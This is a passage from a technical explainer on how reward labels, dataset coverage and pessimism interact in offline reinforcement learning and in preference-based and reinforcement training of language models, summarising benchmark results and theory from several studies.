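The difference comes from who determines the support. For an offline algorithm, other people determine it through their choices, including when to stop recording. An online algorithm extends its support by acting. Once it has tried every pair, the constraint in Li and colleagues' problem excludes nothing, and the labels alone rank the policies. The labels then have to rank every policy well, including those a sensible engineer would not have recorded. In the offline case, they only have to rank the policies that stay in the data, so if those are all good, even reversed labels lead to a good policy.

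This contrast assumes that the online learner explores. An online learner that never happened to push from B would also stay upright under reversed labels, at least for a while. But nothing in its training would keep it upright, and on each further attempt it could learn that falling over ends the losses.

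## Experiments that change the reward and keep the data

If coverage and pessimism can make up for bad reward labels, zeroing or reversing the rewards should hurt performance only a little on some datasets but a lot on others. Researchers have tested this mainly on D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated robots, mazes and road traffic that is a standard benchmark for offline algorithms.

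### Zeros and averages

Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, came across the effect while preparing a different experiment. They wanted to learn rewards from people's comparisons, so they needed tasks where a good reward would make a difference. To find some, they replaced every reward label in a dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained as usual. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) extended the study in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They tried four algorithms and tabulated returns for one, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), averaged over three runs. The hopper is the one-legged robot, and the half-cheetah is a two-legged runner.

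| Recordings | Correct labels | All average | All zero | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| Hopper, untrained | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 | 18.3 |
| Half-cheetah, partly trained | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 | −285.8 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 |
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
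| Merging traffic | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 |

The partly trained robots did almost as well without informative labels. In the medium maze and in traffic, the policy trained without them did worse than random actions. In the maze data, a ball rolls to one randomly chosen place after another, so only the labels identify the target.

A score that holds up when the reward labels change isn't necessarily good. On the expert half-cheetah data, AWR did about equally badly with any labels. With correct labels it scored 467.8, compared with 4096.0 on data from the partly trained half-cheetah.

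AWR copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to higher returns. The weight is

$$\exp\!\big((R-V)/\beta\big),$$

where $R$ is the return that followed the action, $V$ is the return expected from that state, and $\beta$ sets how much the difference matters. If all rewards are zero, every weight is 1 and AWR becomes behavior cloning. With a constant reward above zero, $R$ depends only on how long the recording continues. Suppose every label is 1, one recording lasts another 100 steps and another lasts 20. With $V=60$, $\beta=20$ and no discounting, the first gets about 55 times the weight of the second. A constant label below zero would favor the short recording instead.

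Shin and colleagues point out that AWR can therefore still use an uninformative label to distinguish the recordings that ended early. Their results fit this. Hopper recordings stop when the hopper falls, and the average label did better than the zero label on all five hopper datasets. Half-cheetah recordings never stop early, and the average label did better on three of those datasets and worse on two.

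They also built a task in which the length of a run carried no information. A pole is hinged to a cart that slides along a track, and the usual version ends when the pole tips over. They removed that rule and recorded 1,000 runs of random actions, each exactly 200 steps long. From this data they trained three policies, each with a reward learned from a different set of preferences. One policy kept the pole balanced and in view for 111 steps per run, compared with 23 in the recordings. Another increased clockwise spinning from 71 steps to 128, and the third increased counterclockwise spinning from 72 to 190. Changing the reward did change the behavior when the data was varied and no run ended early.

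### Sixteen thousand agents

Li and colleagues ran a much larger study and learned of this work only after submitting theirs. They trained about 16,000 agents, some 6,600 of them only to choose settings for the others. For the reward labels, they used the correct values, zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct values with the sign reversed.

Two of their five algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, are among the nine with proofs of pessimism, while implicit and conservative Q-learning are not. The fifth, the decision transformer, instead predicts which action would follow in a recording with a given return.

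The next table shows ATAC's results on D4RL. Each score averages ten runs on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. "Replay" recordings come from a robot's training up to the partly trained level, so they mix several levels of skill. "Mixed" recordings are half from a partly trained policy and half from an expert. For the runs with wrong labels, Li and colleagues deleted the steps on which a robot falls. The third column allows a fair comparison by giving the result with correct labels and the same deletion.

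| Recordings | Cloning | Correct | Correct, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, untrained | 3.6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, partly trained | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper, expert | 110.6 | 111.1 | 111.4 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Walker, partly trained | 68.1 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
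| Walker, replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 80.2 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Half-cheetah, partly trained | 42.2 | 51.2 | n/a | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 67.9 | 91.5 | n/a | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | n/a | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the partly trained hopper, all three kinds of wrong label did slightly better than correct ones. Episode lengths help explain this. The robot stayed up for an average of 808 steps out of a possible 1,000 with correct labels, and 998 with reversed labels.

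The hopper gets 1 point per step for staying up, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. D4RL's reference returns for the hopper are about −20 for a random policy and 3,234 for an expert. Converting the scores with these returns gives roughly 3.4 points per step with correct labels and 3.0 with reversed ones. So the robot with reversed labels hopped a little more slowly, but it almost never fell.

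### Why the long recordings are good ones

A hopper recording ends when the robot drops too low, tilts too far or moves a joint too fast. The partly trained hopper moves at a fairly steady pace, so its return is almost proportional to the time it stays up. In these data, a recording is long only if the robot did well.

That connection comes from the rule for ending a recording, not from the reward labels. A pessimistic algorithm learns it because a short recording leads to a state with no further data.

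Recording length, though, gives the algorithm information about staying up, not about making progress. The untrained hopper's recordings last 22 steps on average. With reversed labels, ATAC used them to train a policy that lasted 959 steps. The policy had learned to stand: its score of 30.5 works out to about 1 point per step, which is what the robot earns for staying up without going anywhere.

On the untrained hopper, much of the apparent advantage of reversed labels over correct ones comes from deleting the falls. Reversed labels score 30.5 and correct labels score 5.6, but correct labels score 18.8 when the falls are also deleted for them.

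### Where wrong labels failed

In the replay recordings, a robot can survive in several ways. With correct labels and the falls deleted, ATAC scored 99.4 on the hopper, and reversing the labels halved that. PSPI scored even lower with reversed labels, at 31.0, but lasted the full 1,000 steps in every run, which again comes to about 1 point per step. Replay data include clumsy early attempts, so they presumably contain enough standing still for a policy to do only that. Reversed labels penalize standing less than hopping, and pessimism penalizes neither.

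Falling doesn't end a half-cheetah recording, so every recording lasts 1,000 steps and its length doesn't indicate how good the behavior was. On data from the partly trained policy, training with wrong reward labels gave about the same score as cloning, while correct labels gave nine points more.

On the mixed data the damage was much larger. The partly trained half of these recordings averages 40.7, and the expert half 88.1. With reversed labels, ATAC scored 41.0, PSPI 42.2 and conservative Q-learning 42.4. Apparently these three algorithms stayed inside the data and learned the slower of the two recorded behaviors. Implicit Q-learning scored slightly below that behavior, at 37.9. Cloning, which does not use the labels, scored 67.9, so it would have been safer here than a pessimistic method that does use them.

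Some failures with wrong reward labels can't be attributed to the labels, because they also occur with correct ones. On the partly trained walker, conservative Q-learning scored 81.4 with correct labels and 2.0 when the labels were all zero. But it also scored only 2.1 with correct labels after the researchers deleted the falls from the data. Li and colleagues suggest that the algorithm's value estimates become unstable when the data contain no marked endings.

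### Robot arms

The other large set of experiments used Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm does jobs such as opening a drawer or pushing an object to a target. For each of 15 tasks, Li and colleagues recorded 110 attempts by a hand-written controller, 100 of them with random disturbances added to its movements. They then tested the learned policies on 50 goal positions that weren't in the data. These are ATAC's success rates on four tasks:

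| Task | Cloning | Correct | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 58% | 82% | 88% | 83% | 92% |
| Reach a point | 59% | 86% | 81% | 83% | 81% |
| Push an object | 19% | 48% | 48% | 34% | 27% |
| Open a drawer | 88% | 72% | 35% | 41% | 69% |

The peg result is surprising because the reversed labels reward failure. Li and colleagues shifted the correct rewards to lie between −1 and 0, so each reversed label lies between 0 and 1. A failed attempt that lasts the full 500 steps therefore collects more reward under the reversed labels than a quick success.

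The way the recordings end counts against failure. Only a successful recording carries the flag that lets the arm remain at the goal. A failed one times out, and the algorithm treats what comes next as the worst case. It must carry that estimate back through as many as 500 steps, and not every method managed this. Implicit Q-learning, for example, inserted the peg 60 percent of the time with correct labels and 11 percent with reversed ones.

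Li and colleagues added the success flag themselves. Every attempt in the original Meta-World runs for 500 steps, and they say such data generally have no helpful bias. The arm results are therefore good evidence that a recording rule can replace a reward, but they don't show that existing robot data follow such a rule.

### Deleting the unsafe steps

The theory also predicts that a pessimistic learner trained only on safe states will stay among them. To test this, Li and colleagues used 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, where a simulated point robot or car moves around hazards and each violation is recorded as a cost. They deleted every step with a cost, left the reward labels unchanged, and trained ATAC and PSPI as usual, with no other safety measures.

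On the benchmark's scale, a policy is safe if its total cost is at most 1. ATAC met that limit on nine of the 16 tasks and PSPI on six. Li and colleagues compared these results with the best specialized safety algorithm on each task, which trains on all the data and uses the costs. Those algorithms met the limit on seven tasks. Matching them by deleting rows from a dataset is a good result, although it comes from three runs per task and settings chosen after looking at the costs.

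It went badly wrong on the circle tasks, in which the robot earns reward by driving in a circle while staying within boundaries:

| Circle task | ATAC cost | PSPI cost | Best specialized algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, level 1 | 2.79 | 2.39 | 0.69 |
| Point robot, level 2 | 4.45 | 2.84 | 1.05 |
| Car, level 1 | 5.51 | 5.92 | 1.73 |
| Car, level 2 | 5.96 | 5.99 | 2.53 |

Li and colleagues suspect that safe behavior is hard to learn from these recordings, since other methods struggle with them too. That can only be part of the explanation, because the specialized algorithms had less than half of ATAC's cost on every circle task and were safe on the first. Both pessimistic algorithms also failed on the harder goal task for the point robot, with costs of 2.30 and 2.55.

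The theorem requires that some policy can stay within the filtered data, and one possibility is that none can. If a car is already moving fast toward a boundary when the safe data run out, every action it can take may lead outside those data.

### Imitation, leaks and easy benchmarks

These algorithms all stay close to their data in some way, so they may just be imitating it. Imitation is enough to explain the results on expert recordings, as Shin and colleagues proposed in 2021. It also explains the results for the partly trained half-cheetah. It probably explains the decision transformer's results too, since that algorithm scored between 78 and 82 on the mixed half-cheetah data with every kind of label.

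But imitation doesn't explain the hopper result. Cloning the partly trained hopper gave a score of 53.3 and episodes of 541 steps, while ATAC with wrong labels scored above 91 and nearly always reached 1,000 steps. A clone trained only on the longest recordings would be a closer comparison, but Li and colleagues didn't include one among their baselines. It might have done well on the partly trained hopper, though someone would have had to decide in advance to copy the long recordings.

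The leak that Shin and colleagues found in AWR raises another doubt, because a flag at the end of a recording can act as a hidden reward. But Li and colleagues had deleted the final steps, including the flags, in the hopper and walker experiments. Such a leak would also have worked against the observed result, since a flagged ending makes falling attractive under reversed labels.

In a broader sense the objection is correct. The learner does get information about falling, because the recordings stop when the robot falls. Someone decided, directly or through a rule, that a fallen robot wasn't worth recording any further, and that decision gives the learner some of the information a reward would. This is compatible with the coverage explanation, since it describes how the coverage came about.

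Li and colleagues chose their settings by the true score, which makes the results somewhat better than a user could expect and adds noise. On the mixed hopper data with random labels, the settings they chose for PSPI averaged 101.1 over two trial runs but 58.8 over the ten final runs.

Another possibility is that the benchmarks are unusually easy. Many of the datasets come from one or two trained policies, and stopping the simulator at the first fall narrows the data further. Li and colleagues agree that this is a problem for comparing algorithms, because a high score may come from the data rather than from the algorithm's ability to maximize reward. They recommend training with wrong reward labels as well as correct ones to tell which is responsible.

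### Putting a number on the bias

They also turn the wrong-label runs into an estimate of how strongly a dataset favors good behavior. Let $\hat J^*$ be an estimate of the best possible return, and let the other terms be the true returns of policies trained on zero, random and reversed labels:

$$\text{estimated bias}=\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{rand}},J_{\text{neg}}),\,0\}} .$$

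Taking 100 as the best possible score, the worst of ATAC's three runs on the partly trained hopper data scored 91.5, so the estimated bias is $100/8.5$, or about 12. For the mixed half-cheetah data, the estimate is $100/59$, or about 1.7. On the expert hopper data, even the worst run scored above 100, which makes the denominator zero and the estimate infinite.

The estimate also depends on the assumed best possible score and the learning algorithm. Raising the best possible score from 100 to 111, which ATAC reached on the expert hopper data, cuts the first figure from 12 to less than 6. Using conservative Q-learning instead, whose worst run on the same recordings scored 36.9, cuts it to 1.6. The formula uses only three labelings, while the definition of positive data bias covers a whole class. Labels designed to mislead might do more harm than any of the three, so a high estimate can't establish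 that a conclusion is reward-robust for the class.

Still, taking the worst run is the right idea. Shin and colleagues measure the drop in performance from correct labels to the *best* of the uninformative alternatives, which hides some failures. They report no drop for the untrained hopper because the average label did well, even though the zero label reduced the return by three-quarters.

### Choosing datasets on which labels matter

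*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* sets aside D4RL, where wrong labels often work, and uses new recordings, most of them logs of a robot arm's training that stop when it succeeds about half the time. Such logs resemble the replay data, with plenty of failure in them. Training implicit Q-learning on the three wrong labelings confirmed that they were suitable:

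| Task | Correct | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box | 93.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Open a drawer | 100.0% | 25.7% | 22.3% | 0.0% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 78.8% | 24.7% | 23.4% | 0.1% |

Li and colleagues had also used the box task with the same algorithm, but on their own recordings of a disturbed controller. The algorithm succeeded 58 percent of the time with correct labels and 54 percent with zeros. The two experiments also differ in some settings, such as the discount factor, so the recordings may not account for the whole contrast. Still, the contrast shows that a success rate means little without the wrong-label runs for comparison. A learned reward that led to 54 percent success on the training logs would be strong evidence that the reward contained something useful, while the same rate on the controller's recordings would be no better than the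 result with zeros.

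## What coverage a language model needs before a reward can work

Coverage is a matter of degree for language models, whereas a robot's log either contains a movement or doesn't. A language model gives nearly every possible text some probability, but most texts are so unlikely that they will never appear in training. Coverage therefore depends on how much probability the base model or the preference data give to the responses that matter. When coverage is poor, a model trained offline on a fixed set of comparisons may end up favoring responses that nobody compared, and a model trained online on its own responses may never write the one its designers want to reward.

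### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

A preference dataset usually consists of prompts, each with two responses and a record of which one a person preferred. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on these comparisons without training a reward model or generating new responses.

DPO starts from the formula for the best KL-penalized policy, $\pi^*=\pi_0\exp(r/\beta)/Z$. Solving it for the reward gives

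$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

so any policy implies a reward for which it would be the best one. The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt and cancels when we compare two of them. Putting the difference into the usual model of human comparisons gives the loss, here in the form that Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, use:

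$$\mathcal L(\pi)=-\,\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, and the base model gives each a probability of 1/3. The data compare only a and b, and people prefer a in 10 of every 11 comparisons. With $\beta=1$, the losses are:

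| | a | b | c | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| First policy | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Second policy | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.30 |

With equal reference probabilities, the loss depends only on the ratio of a's probability to b's, which is 10 for both trained policies. The data therefore determine this ratio, but not whether c is rare. The identified set contains every policy of the form $(10t,\,t,\,1-11t)$, so the probability of c can be anything from 0 to just under 1.

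Each policy also implies a reward for c that nobody supplied. If we set the reward of b to zero, the first policy is optimal when the reward of c is −2.2, and the second when it is 4.5.

The policy that training finds depends on the model's inductive bias. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simple model in which three responses lie along a line and their log-probabilities change at a constant rate along it. If b is halfway between a and c, making a ten times as likely as b makes b ten times as likely as c, which gives almost exactly the first policy. If a is halfway between b and c, the same change makes c ten times as likely as a, which gives approximately the second policy.

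In the second case, both compared responses become less probable, including the one people preferred. Researchers have seen this in real DPO training. Song and colleagues point out that it can be desirable, because the best response may be missing from the data and resemble the preferred one more than the rejected one. But c could also be worse than both, and we can't tell which is true from comparisons of a and b.

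### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues ask how much coverage would guarantee a good result. They assume that the base model wrote the responses in the comparisons. Their *global coverage* condition is all-policy coverage, with a constant $C$ such that

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\le C\qquad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

"Every policy" includes one that always gives the base model's least likely response, so the base model must give each response a probability of at least $1/C$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ sequences of 100 tokens, so $C$ must be at least about $10^{470}$.

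If the condition holds, the DPO policy falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the average squared error of its implied rewards on the base model's responses. If the condition fails, a small $\epsilon$ does not guarantee this. Suppose the base model produces a and b with probability one half each and never produces c, and the best policy is $(0.9,\,0.1,\,0)$. A policy whose implied rewards for a and b are both too low by 0.05 is $(0.856,\,0.095,\,0.049)$. The ratio of a to b is still correct, but the probabilities must sum to one, so the remaining 5 percent goes to c. Because the base model never produces c, the policy's KL divergence from it is infinite. In a real language model, c would have a tiny probability instead of zero, and the divergence would be large but finite.

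*Local coverage* requires the same bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the base model. This is enough for online training because the KL penalty applies to responses that the current policy writes. If the policy begins to produce c, c will appear among the samples and the penalty will rise. DPO computes its loss only on the recorded comparisons, so its loss doesn't change. When the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the best policy under the online objective can't have a divergence above $2R/\beta$, since it would score worse than the base model. The guarantee has the same form as before but uses the local constant, which is never larger than the global one.

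The contrast depends on the scores being bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model with unbounded scores could rate c so highly that online training would fail in the same way, although engineers commonly clip or normalize scores. The local constant can also be enormous. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the divergence can reach 20, so a policy could give a tenth of its probability to a response that it makes about $e^{200}$ times as likely as the base model does. Song and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is too weak a form of pessimism to work when the data cover only the best policy. An explicitly pessimistic algorithm can work with that coverage but is computationally impractical for language models.

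### Adding samples without labels

Their remedy, *hybrid preference optimization* (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty on responses that the current policy generates. These responses need no labels, because the penalty depends only on their probabilities under the current policy and the reference model.

In the example with three responses, a small penalty of this kind leaves $a$ about ten times as likely as $b$ and selects the policy closest to the base model among those that fit. If the base model gives each response a probability of 1/3, the resulting probabilities of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are about $(0.52,\,0.05,\,0.42)$. If it gives $c$ only 0.1 percent and splits the rest evenly, $c$ ends up at about 0.15 percent. The penalty keeps rare responses rare, but it provides no information about whether a common response is any good, so judging $c$ requires a comparison that includes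 it.

Song and colleagues tested HyPO on summarizing online posts, with GPT-4 as the judge and three runs per method. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 44.4 percent with DPO to 50.5 percent with HyPO, and the divergence from the base model fell from 69 to 49. Full online training still achieved a higher win rate than HyPO. In a test of chat ability, DPO lowered the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 8.10 to 7.75 out of 10, while HyPO left it at 8.09. These results are only indirect evidence for the coverage explanation, because the experiments didn't vary the coverage of the comparisons.

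### The coverage principle

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study how well a base model covers good responses through *best-of-N* sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. They define the *coverage profile* as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y|x)}{\hat\pi(y|x)}\ge N\right],$$

where $\pi_D$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat\pi$ is the model. This is the share of responses, drawn from the training distribution, that the model makes at least $N$ times too unlikely, so a lower number is better. Chen and colleagues prove that a low profile for good responses is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. They say that the corresponding requirement for reinforcement learning is less well understood.

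The *coverage principle* is the finding that training a model to predict the next token tends to produce good coverage, even when its prediction loss remains high. Each training response that a model makes $N$ times too unlikely adds about $\log N$ to its loss relative to the true distribution, so a model with many such responses can't be the one that fits the data best. But the model inherits this coverage from its training text. If the text contains no good responses to a task, the principle gives no reason to expect them from the model.

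Prediction loss can nevertheless be a poor guide to coverage, because it is an average. For example, one model might give every response in the data one-eighth of its true probability, so its loss exceeds the minimum by $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. Another might give 90 percent of responses the correct probability and the rest a millionth of theirs, for an excess loss of about 1.4. The second model has lower loss but worse coverage. At $N=10$, its coverage profile is 10 percent, while the first model's is 0, and even 100,000 samples from the second model would be unlikely to include any of the responses it makes too unlikely.

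Loss also accumulates over the length of a response. An excess loss of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over a thousand tokens. If we knew only the loss, the general bound in *The Coverage Principle* would require about $10^{44}$ samples to bring the uncovered share below 10 percent. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence from the data grew in proportion to sequence length, but the coverage profile at the end of training did not depend on length.

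Rare responses cause a similar discrepancy. Suppose one response in a thousand is "yes" and the rest are "no". A sample of 500 has a 61 percent chance of containing no "yes". A model that copies the sample's frequencies would then give "yes" zero probability and have an infinite expected loss, even though it misses only 0.1 percent of responses.

In the graph-reasoning experiments, the divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. Choosing the version of the model with the lowest divergence gave worse results for large $N$ than a selection method designed for coverage. Choosing a base model by its prediction loss could therefore result in one that is harder to improve with rewards.

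### A quotation the model rarely writes

Clay and colleagues manipulated coverage directly. They trained models from Alibaba's open Qwen family to write a particular film quotation, 68 characters long. A model received a reward for writing it, somewhat less if it added other text, and zero for anything else. They started from each unmodified model, from a version that they had first trained on examples of the quotation, and from a version that they had trained to avoid it. The table shows how often the first two versions wrote the quotation before and after reinforcement learning, out of 10,000 samples:

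| Model | Unmodified: before | After | With examples: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

The versions trained to avoid the quotation started at zero and stayed there.

The rows are better evidence than the first two columns, because each row compares a model with itself. The columns compare different models, so differences in size or training could explain part of the pattern. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four, learned nothing from the reward alone but learned the quotation perfectly after seeing examples.

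A small difference in the initial success rate can greatly change how often a model has a reward to learn from. In a batch of 100 responses, the chance that at least one earns a reward is 97 percent if the success rate is 3.52 percent, but only 38 percent if it is 0.48 percent. Common training algorithms raise the probability of responses that score above the batch's average and lower the probability of the rest, so the model learns nothing from a batch in which every response scores zero. Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 steps before its success rate rose sharply.

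If the quotation appears in none of 10,000 samples, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.03 percent. But if it never appears during training, changing its reward label from 1 to 0 or −1 would make no difference. The same is true of actions missing from an offline log.

### Partial credit

Clay and colleagues then replaced the pass-or-fail reward with one that measures how many single-character edits would turn the response into the quotation. Under this reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8 percent instead of 10 percent, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7 percent instead of 0.71 percent. All versions that started at zero stayed at zero. Partial credit also had a drawback, because a response with one wrong letter already earns about 0.99, so correcting that letter adds little reward. When Qwen3-1.7B had already seen examples, it matched the quotation less often with this reward than with pass-or-fail.

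They repeated the comparison on a problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. The task is to count the pairs of integers $(x,y)$, each from −100 to 100, that satisfy $12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$. The left side factors into $(4x-3y)(3x+2y)$. The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67. Both counts include $(0,0)$, so the answer is 117.

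A second language model judged each attempt on five steps, such as finding the relation between $x$ and $y$ and subtracting the duplicate pair. Later steps earned more than earlier ones, so that a model couldn't do well by stopping halfway. All five steps together were worth 0.6, as was the near miss of 118, and the correct answer was worth 1. The policy lost points for repeating itself to collect more credit. These are the success rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 128 samples each:

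| Training | Unmodified | With examples | Trained to avoid the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 26.6% | 0% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 10.2% | 85.9% | 0% |
| Partial credit | 92.2% | 86.7% | 0% |

Nearly all the unmodified model's improvement came from scoring the steps. Clay and colleagues read some of its solutions and found that the model had combined partial arguments into valid ones that differed from the example solution they had used.

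Partial credit worked for models that already succeeded occasionally, but it produced no successes where the measured success rate was zero. These results support a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behavior the base model almost never shows. Partial credit also required a judge that knew the steps of the solution. The researchers trained and tested on the same problem, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the model got better at mathematics.

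The starting rate doesn't determine the result on its own either, so no single threshold for adequate coverage applies to every model and task. With pass-or-fail rewards, one model that started at 3.5 percent learned the quotation almost perfectly, while another that started at 3.9 percent reached only 10 percent on the competition problem.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

These experiments bear on a dispute that began in 2025. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, studied models that had trained on mathematics, programming and visual problems, where a program checks the final answer. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models did much better on a single attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and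 then overtook them. Here are their results for one 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems that it had not trained on:

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Both trends can occur together. Suppose a model solves one problem 20 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time. Training raises the first rate to 80 percent and lowers the second to 0.1 percent. Average accuracy rises from 10.5 to about 40 percent, but the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92 to 23 percent.

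Yue and colleagues argue that this kind of training mostly re-weights abilities the base model already has. On the 2024 AIME, the trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and the base model solved those 19 and four more. The base model also gave fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, although that check covered only two problems. By contrast, *distillation*, which trains a smaller model on solutions written by a stronger one, produced a model that outperformed its base model at every number of attempts.

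Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. The objection is strong for the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 percent chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, as judged by another language model. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The difference was small on two easier tests, and training did not improve results on a test with many physics questions.

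Lucky answers can't be the whole explanation, however. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming, where a guess will almost never pass all the tests. They also read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found correct reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. Wen and colleagues prove that rewarding answers alone makes correct reasoning more common, provided it leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. But the proof concerns reasoning that the model already samples with some probability, so it explains how rare correct reasoning can become common, which is compatible with re-weighting.

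Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the individual token choices that explain a trained model's improvement over its base model. They had a base model with 4 billion parameters write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used the trained model's first choice for the next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This happened at about 4 percent of positions. On a single attempt, the base model alone solved 10.0 percent of the problems, the trained model solved 19.3 percent, and the combination solved 18.4 percent, so the substitutions produced about 90 percent of the improvement. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model does, produced 35 percent of the improvement.

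The reward determines which of the base model's responses become more likely during training, and these are not simply the ones that were already likely. If they were, sampling more heavily from the likely responses would have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues tried this and found no consistent gain on the AIME problems.

Whether the result counts as a new ability depends partly on whether coverage is judged by individual tokens or by whole solutions. The combined solutions average 6,217 tokens, of which about 250 come from the trained model. Even if the base model would have chosen each of those tokens half the time, it would choose all 250 only about once in $10^{75}$ responses. So a base model can have a good chance of making each choice in a solution and still almost never produce the whole solution. Many of the replaced tokens only changed the wording, though, so the base model may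 have other ways to reach the same answer. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish that training creates reasoning the base model could not have produced.

### Missing responses and missing feedback

A pass-or-fail reward works only if the base model sometimes produces fully correct solutions, whereas partial credit can work if the model gets individual steps right. Suppose a solution has five steps and the model gets each one right 30 percent of the time. Only about one response in 400 gets all five right, but 30 percent of responses earn credit for the first step. Once training makes that step reliable, more responses reach the second step.

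The unmodified model on the competition problem was in this position. Its coverage of the steps was good enough, since the same model reached 92 percent with partial credit. It stopped at 10 percent because the reward was sparse. Drawing more samples per training step might also have helped, because a larger batch is more likely to include a rare success that earns the reward, but it would have taken more compute.

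Better feedback was not enough for the models that started at zero. With partial credit on the competition problem, the version trained to avoid the solution raised its average reward to about 0.6, the amount available for the steps alone, but it never gave the correct answer. Coverage was the limit here, at least with the rewards and the amount of sampling that Clay and colleagues tried. Adding examples of the quotation first worked for Qwen3-8B. Distillation does something similar for reasoning by training on solutions that the base model would rarely write.

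Neither explanation accounts for the decline from 69.1 to 63.9 percent that Yue and colleagues found. The base model could already solve those problems, and the checker would have rewarded it for doing so. Training raised the average success rate but made the model less likely to solve problems that it had solved only occasionally. Zhang and colleagues' combined model suggests that this trade-off is avoidable. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5 percent, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model and 61.6 percent for the base model, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance.

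## Random, wrong and exploitable rewards in language models

A language model can get better at mathematics from rewards that contain no information about which answers are right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics. The model solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, before training and about 71 percent after training on rewards assigned by coin flip.

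### Five rewards for one model

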